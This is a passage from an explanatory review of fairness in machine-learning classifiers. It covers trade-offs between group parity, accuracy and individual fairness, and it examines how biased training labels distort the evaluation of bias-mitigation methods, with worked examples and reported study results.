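| Language model, no examples | 76.8%, 26.2 | 64.3%, 60.8 | 77.9%, 8.7 |
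| Language model, mitigated | 78.5%, 15.4 | 59.0%, 38.9 | 66.9%, 3.7 |

On average over the six tasks, the mitigated conventional classifiers had 48.3% smaller parity gaps and 11.1% higher accuracy than the mitigated language model. On the credit data, mitigation lowered the language model's accuracy by 11 points to close a gap of only five points.

The overall result held when Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with stronger language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking). With sex as the protected attribute, the conventional methods still had a parity gap 48.6% smaller than the average for these models, and their accuracy was 8.9% higher. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the difference may be smaller today.

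Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because their test data had equal numbers from each group and each label. When Li and colleagues replaced such a test set with one that had the natural proportions, the average parity gap rose by 138.4%. They also retrained a language model on all the training data. This helped, but it gave no significant advantage in fairness over the conventional methods and improved predictive performance in only 37.5% of comparisons. For tabular data, a small classifier with a well-chosen mitigation method is cheaper than a language model and, on this evidence, works better.

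### Flips and gradients as λ rises

All the curves described so far use a group metric. A curve for the flip rate could look very different.

Two recent studies plot or optimise individual measures of fairness. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of predictions for similar people. Their training procedure minimises:

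prediction loss + λ × average squared difference from similar people

Raising λ makes the treatment of similar people more consistent but increases prediction loss. A consistent classifier can still have a high flip rate. If the measure of similarity includes sex, most of a woman's nearest neighbours may be women. An employer who hired every man and no women could then appear perfectly consistent, even though changing anyone's sex would reverse the decision. Zhao and Ng point out that differences from individual neighbours can also cancel out in the average.

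*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets people set separate weights for accuracy and eight fairness measures. Four of the measures compare pairs of people from different groups with similar merit, which the researchers estimate from a feature they consider fair, such as a credit score. When they changed the weights on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, they found trade-offs among the fairness measures and between fairness and accuracy. The four pairwise measures come closer to the attribute-flip test, but the two people in a pair can still differ in other features, including proxies.

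Neither study plots a curve for the flip rate or the gradient with respect to the protected attribute. The loan example suggests what such a curve might show. Suppose that the lender uses a lottery to decide which people in group B with a score of 0.3 get a loan, and that changing a person's group would change neither their score nor their lottery number.

| Extra people accepted from B | Parity gap | Expected accuracy | Flip rate |
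|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 74.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 15 points | 71.5% | 11.8% |
| 30 | 0 | 68.5% | 23.6% |

As the lender narrows the parity gap, accuracy falls and the flip rate rises. The lender is therefore improving group fairness at the expense of both accuracy and individual fairness, and the parity gap alone doesn't show the loss of individual fairness.

Stronger mitigation does not always raise the flip rate. If the original classifier directly penalises group B, the flip rate falls until the correction cancels the penalty, then rises.

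Gradients can change in a similar way. In the toy experiment by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, training for parity turned the weight on group membership from positive to negative. If the weight changes smoothly as the mitigation strength λ rises, it must pass through zero at some intermediate value. At that point a person's group has no direct effect on the score, but group 1's average score is still higher because its members have higher measurements. A classifier trained at that strength would pass the attribute-flip test but fail demographic parity.

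## When the labels themselves are biased

The trade-off curves in the previous section measure accuracy by agreement with recorded outcomes. If past discrimination distorted those outcomes, a correct prediction can count as an error. Wick, Panda and Tristan point out in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fairer classifiers, but then judge the classifiers by the same labels.

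Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The employer records 20 of the qualified women as unqualified but records every man correctly. The table compares three classifiers that all judge the men correctly.

| How the classifier treats women | Women accepted | Parity gap | Accuracy for women, by the records | Accuracy for women, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
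| Copies the records | 30 | 20 points | 100% | 80% |
| Judges every woman correctly | 50 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Copies the records, then accepts 20 more at random | 50 | 0 | 80% | 71% |

According to the records, the second and third classifiers both close the gap but lose 20 points of accuracy for women. In fact, the second corrects 20 mistakes and the third adds about nine. Closing the gap can therefore improve accuracy even when it appears to reduce it, but we can't tell from the records alone whether it has.

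### Label bias, selection bias and real differences

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes that disadvantages a group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to others with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than others with the same risk score.

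Selection bias means the people in the data do not represent the population. Favier and colleagues suspect it in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its model learned from data that relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals, fraud by Dutch nationals would be under-represented even if every recorded case was genuine.

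A third possibility is that the groups really do differ in the outcome, perhaps because of unequal schooling. In that case the labels are correct, though the difference may still be unjust.

Closing the parity gap can be the wrong response to selection bias. Suppose that 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones are qualified, whatever their sex, and that half of each sex is experienced. A model that uses these probabilities as scores gives both sexes an average of 50%. But if half of the qualified women are missing from the data, the women who remain have an average score of 44%. The model's scores are still correct, and forcing the gap to zero would distort them. Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap generally remains when selection works against only one group.

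For label bias, they assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true label. If a share f of a group's deserving members get an unfavourable label, and nobody gets a favourable label they don't deserve, then:

recorded probability = (1 − f) × true probability

This limits how much label bias a dataset can contain. Suppose the probabilities in the previous section's loan example came from biased records. Among high scorers in group B, 80% are recorded as having repaid, so f cannot be more than 20%. At that maximum, someone with a recorded repayment probability of 30% has a true probability of 37.5%. That person is still more likely to default than repay, so this kind of label bias would reduce the accuracy lost to parity but not eliminate the loss. Parity would increase accuracy only if the errors fell more heavily on people with low scores.

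The records also don't determine the value of f. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, women's recorded success rate is two thirds of men's at every level of education. Mislabeling one in three deserving women would produce these records, but so would a real difference between the sexes. If f were known, correcting the scores would be equivalent to choosing a separate threshold for each group.

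In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found that label bias led to more discrimination than underrepresentation, especially in combination with strong proxies. They altered the training data of seven datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, by changing favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, removing some or all of the group's members, or doing both. They kept the original labels for testing and so treated them as correct, although the COMPAS labels depend on whom the police arrest.

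### The same students, judged twice

Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders created a dataset with two labels for each person, one based on actual results and one on biased human judgement (Lenders, 2024, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*). They started with existing records of 856 secondary-school students, half of them girls, and used the students' exam results as the fair labels. Everyone had sat the exam, teachers usually mark exams by set criteria, and girls and boys passed at similar rates.

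To obtain biased labels, they had each online participant rank eight of the students and predict their grades. The students' profiles gave details such as study time and alcohol consumption, and used a first name to indicate sex. Some participants first saw material that encouraged a stereotype, either three profiles in which a girl outperformed two boys or a graph suggesting that risks such as absence from school affect boys more. In a pilot study, participants had predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student had a boy's name, which amounts to an attribute-flip test on people.

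Lenders and Calders then labelled the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing. The other four kept their actual results. These figures come from Lenders's counts:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, actual results | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Pass rate, biased labels | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| Share of passing students labelled as failing | 15.0% | 30.3% |
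| Share of failing students labelled as passing | 25.4% | 8.5% |

The judgements widened the gap between girls and boys from 3.5 to 17.8 points. A classifier that predicted every actual result correctly would match only 78.6% of the biased labels.

### Scoring mitigation methods on both sets of labels

Lenders trained classifiers on the biased labels with four mitigation methods, then tested them against both the biased labels and the actual results. Massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction seemed to work well when judged by the biased labels, but when judged by the actual results, they narrowed the gap and were less accurate than a classifier without mitigation. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because the pass rates become more equal but the wrong students pass. Situation testing, which looks for people whom the labels treat worse than similar people in the other group, did better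 when combined with logistic regression. The meta fair classifier was acceptably accurate but left a large gap.

The label counts suggest that massaging did badly because it changes as many girls' labels as boys', although the gap came mainly from misjudging boys. On the whole dataset, it would pass 38 more boys and fail 38 more girls. Of the 180 boys with a failing label, 105 had actually passed, so changing one of these labels at random would be right 58% of the time. But 307 of the 324 girls with a passing label had actually passed, so changing one of theirs at random would be wrong 95% of the time. Massaging chooses borderline cases, which should improve these odds.

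Defrance and colleagues used the same students in their ABCFair comparison. They trained neural networks on the human judgements with several bias mitigation methods, each at a range of strengths. As fairness improved, accuracy fell when measured against the judgements but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased judgements did worse on the actual results, so a developer who relied on the usual evaluation would tend to choose the wrong method.

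This rise in accuracy is hard to reconcile with Lenders's results for massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction. The studies used different classifiers and settings, which may explain some of the difference. The high pass rate also makes it easy to gain accuracy on this dataset. A classifier that passed everyone would match 82.6% of the actual results and have no parity gap. A method can therefore narrow the parity gap and raise accuracy by passing more boys, without getting better at identifying which boys deserve to pass.

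### Modelling how the labels went wrong

In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), developers describe how the bias arose instead of choosing a fairness metric. A developer might write a rule that a bank refuses 10% of people from poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan. The classifier estimates the probability that an applicant can repay, and the rule converts this into the probability that the bank's records show a loan. For someone from a poor neighbourhood, an estimate of 80% becomes 72%. Training compares the converted figure with the records. After training, the developer drops the rule and uses the classifier's own estimate.

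On the student data, this method had a higher F1 score against the actual results than massaging, group-specific thresholds or deleting the sex column. When Adriaensen and colleagues scored all the methods on the biased labels instead, the competing methods looked better than they were.

ProbLog4Fairness had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it error rates they had estimated from the actual results. A developer who has only biased labels can't learn the error rates and the classifier together, since many combinations fit the data equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest checking a small sample. A developer needs correct labels for about 184 deserving members of a group to estimate how often such members get the wrong label, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. In simulations, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm.

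They also simulated groups that really differed in the outcome. Given the right error rate, their method removed the label bias and kept the real difference. The competing mitigation methods pushed the gap towards zero, which removed the real difference along with the bias.

### What biased labels do to each test

Equalized odds compares error rates measured against the labels, so mistakes in the labels can distort the comparison. In the example with 100 women, the classifier that copies the records makes no recorded errors and therefore satisfies equalized odds, but it actually rejects 40% of qualified women and no qualified men. The correct classifier seems to violate equalized odds because it accepts 20 of the 70 women whom the employer recorded as unqualified. Its recorded false-positive rate is 29% for women and zero for men.

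More biased labels can make a classifier look fairer. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The study tested models that mark which parts of a picture belong to an object. In one experiment on CelebA, increasing the label bias shrank the performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the biased labels, but widened it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels.

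*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can estimate the parity gap directly, without learning whether the people it refused would have repaid, because the gap doesn't depend on labels. For metrics that do depend on outcomes, the lender can use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but that adds another possible source of bias.

Attribute flips and gradients don't need labels either, but a classifier trained on biased labels can pass both tests. This could happen with the student data. Participants tended to underestimate students who drank heavily, most of whom were boys. Among these heavy drinkers, they wrongly marked down 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys, so the boys were no worse off than the girls. A classifier that learned to penalise heavy drinking would mark down more boys than girls, but changing a student's sex would not change its decision.

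### Would a few different labels change the decision?

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) test how much a network's prediction for one person depends on possibly biased labels. They change a few labels in the training data, retrain the network and check whether the prediction for that person changes. If it does, they call the altered data a counterfactual dataset.

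Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels out of 10,000. The program therefore ranks the training records by two measures:

- **Influence on the prediction.** In a linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The program uses the size of these weights to estimate which labels matter most to the neural network.
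- **Similarity inside the network.** The program compares which of the network's internal units are active for the training record and for the person being tested.

It averages the two scores, changes the highest-ranked labels and retrains. An auditor can limit the search to people whose prediction already passes the attribute-flip test, and to training labels from the same group with the same outcome. Kim and colleagues allowed changes to about 0.1% of the training labels. The table gives their results for five of the seven datasets.

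| Dataset | Most labels changed | People tested | Predictions changed | Changed with randomly chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 1 | 121 | 20 | 13 |
| German Credit | 1 | 182 | 38 | 17 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Bank | 19 | 200 | 24 | 9 |
| Adult | 28 | 200 | 44 | 15 |

For about a fifth of the people tested on German Credit, changing one of the 600 labels was enough to reverse the prediction. A classifier can therefore make the same prediction for a person whatever their recorded sex, even when that prediction depends on a single questionable label.

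These results measure how sensitive predictions are to labels, not whether the labels are biased. The program doesn't test whether the labels it changes were wrong, and predictions near the threshold may change after almost any alteration to the training data. Retraining with a different random seed can also change decisions, as it did in Lohaus and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues fixed the seed, but changing a label can still alter the course of training. The method is most useful for finding records to check. If an applicant's rejection depends on three old decisions about similar women, someone can review those decisions.

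### How true are the "true" labels?

Datasets with a second, more reliable set of labels are rare and often small, according to Defrance and colleagues. The student dataset has only 856 people, of whom just 149 actually failed. Adriaensen and colleagues also used CelebA photographs for which other researchers had corrected the label "mouth slightly open", but that label isn't used to decide who gets a job or loan.

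The exam results are fair only in a limited sense. Lenders notes that some students may have had private lessons that others could not afford, so a method that tried to correct for unequal preparation would score badly on this dataset even if it succeeded. The biased labels are also limited, because online volunteers with a few facts about a stranger, some of whom had just seen stereotyped material, may make different mistakes from a teacher or an employer.

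Researchers can simulate as many true labels as they want, but their results depend on how they add the bias. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, describe three assumptions in earlier work. Some studies flip only the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, others flip only the advantaged group's unfavourable labels, and Wick and colleagues flip both at the same rate.

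Lenders objects that simulations often choose people at random within a group, whereas real prejudice also depends on their other characteristics, as it did with the students who drank. Participants made errors in both directions for both sexes, which none of those three assumptions produces. Developers may also simulate the same kind of bias that their method assumes, which makes the method look better than it would on real records.
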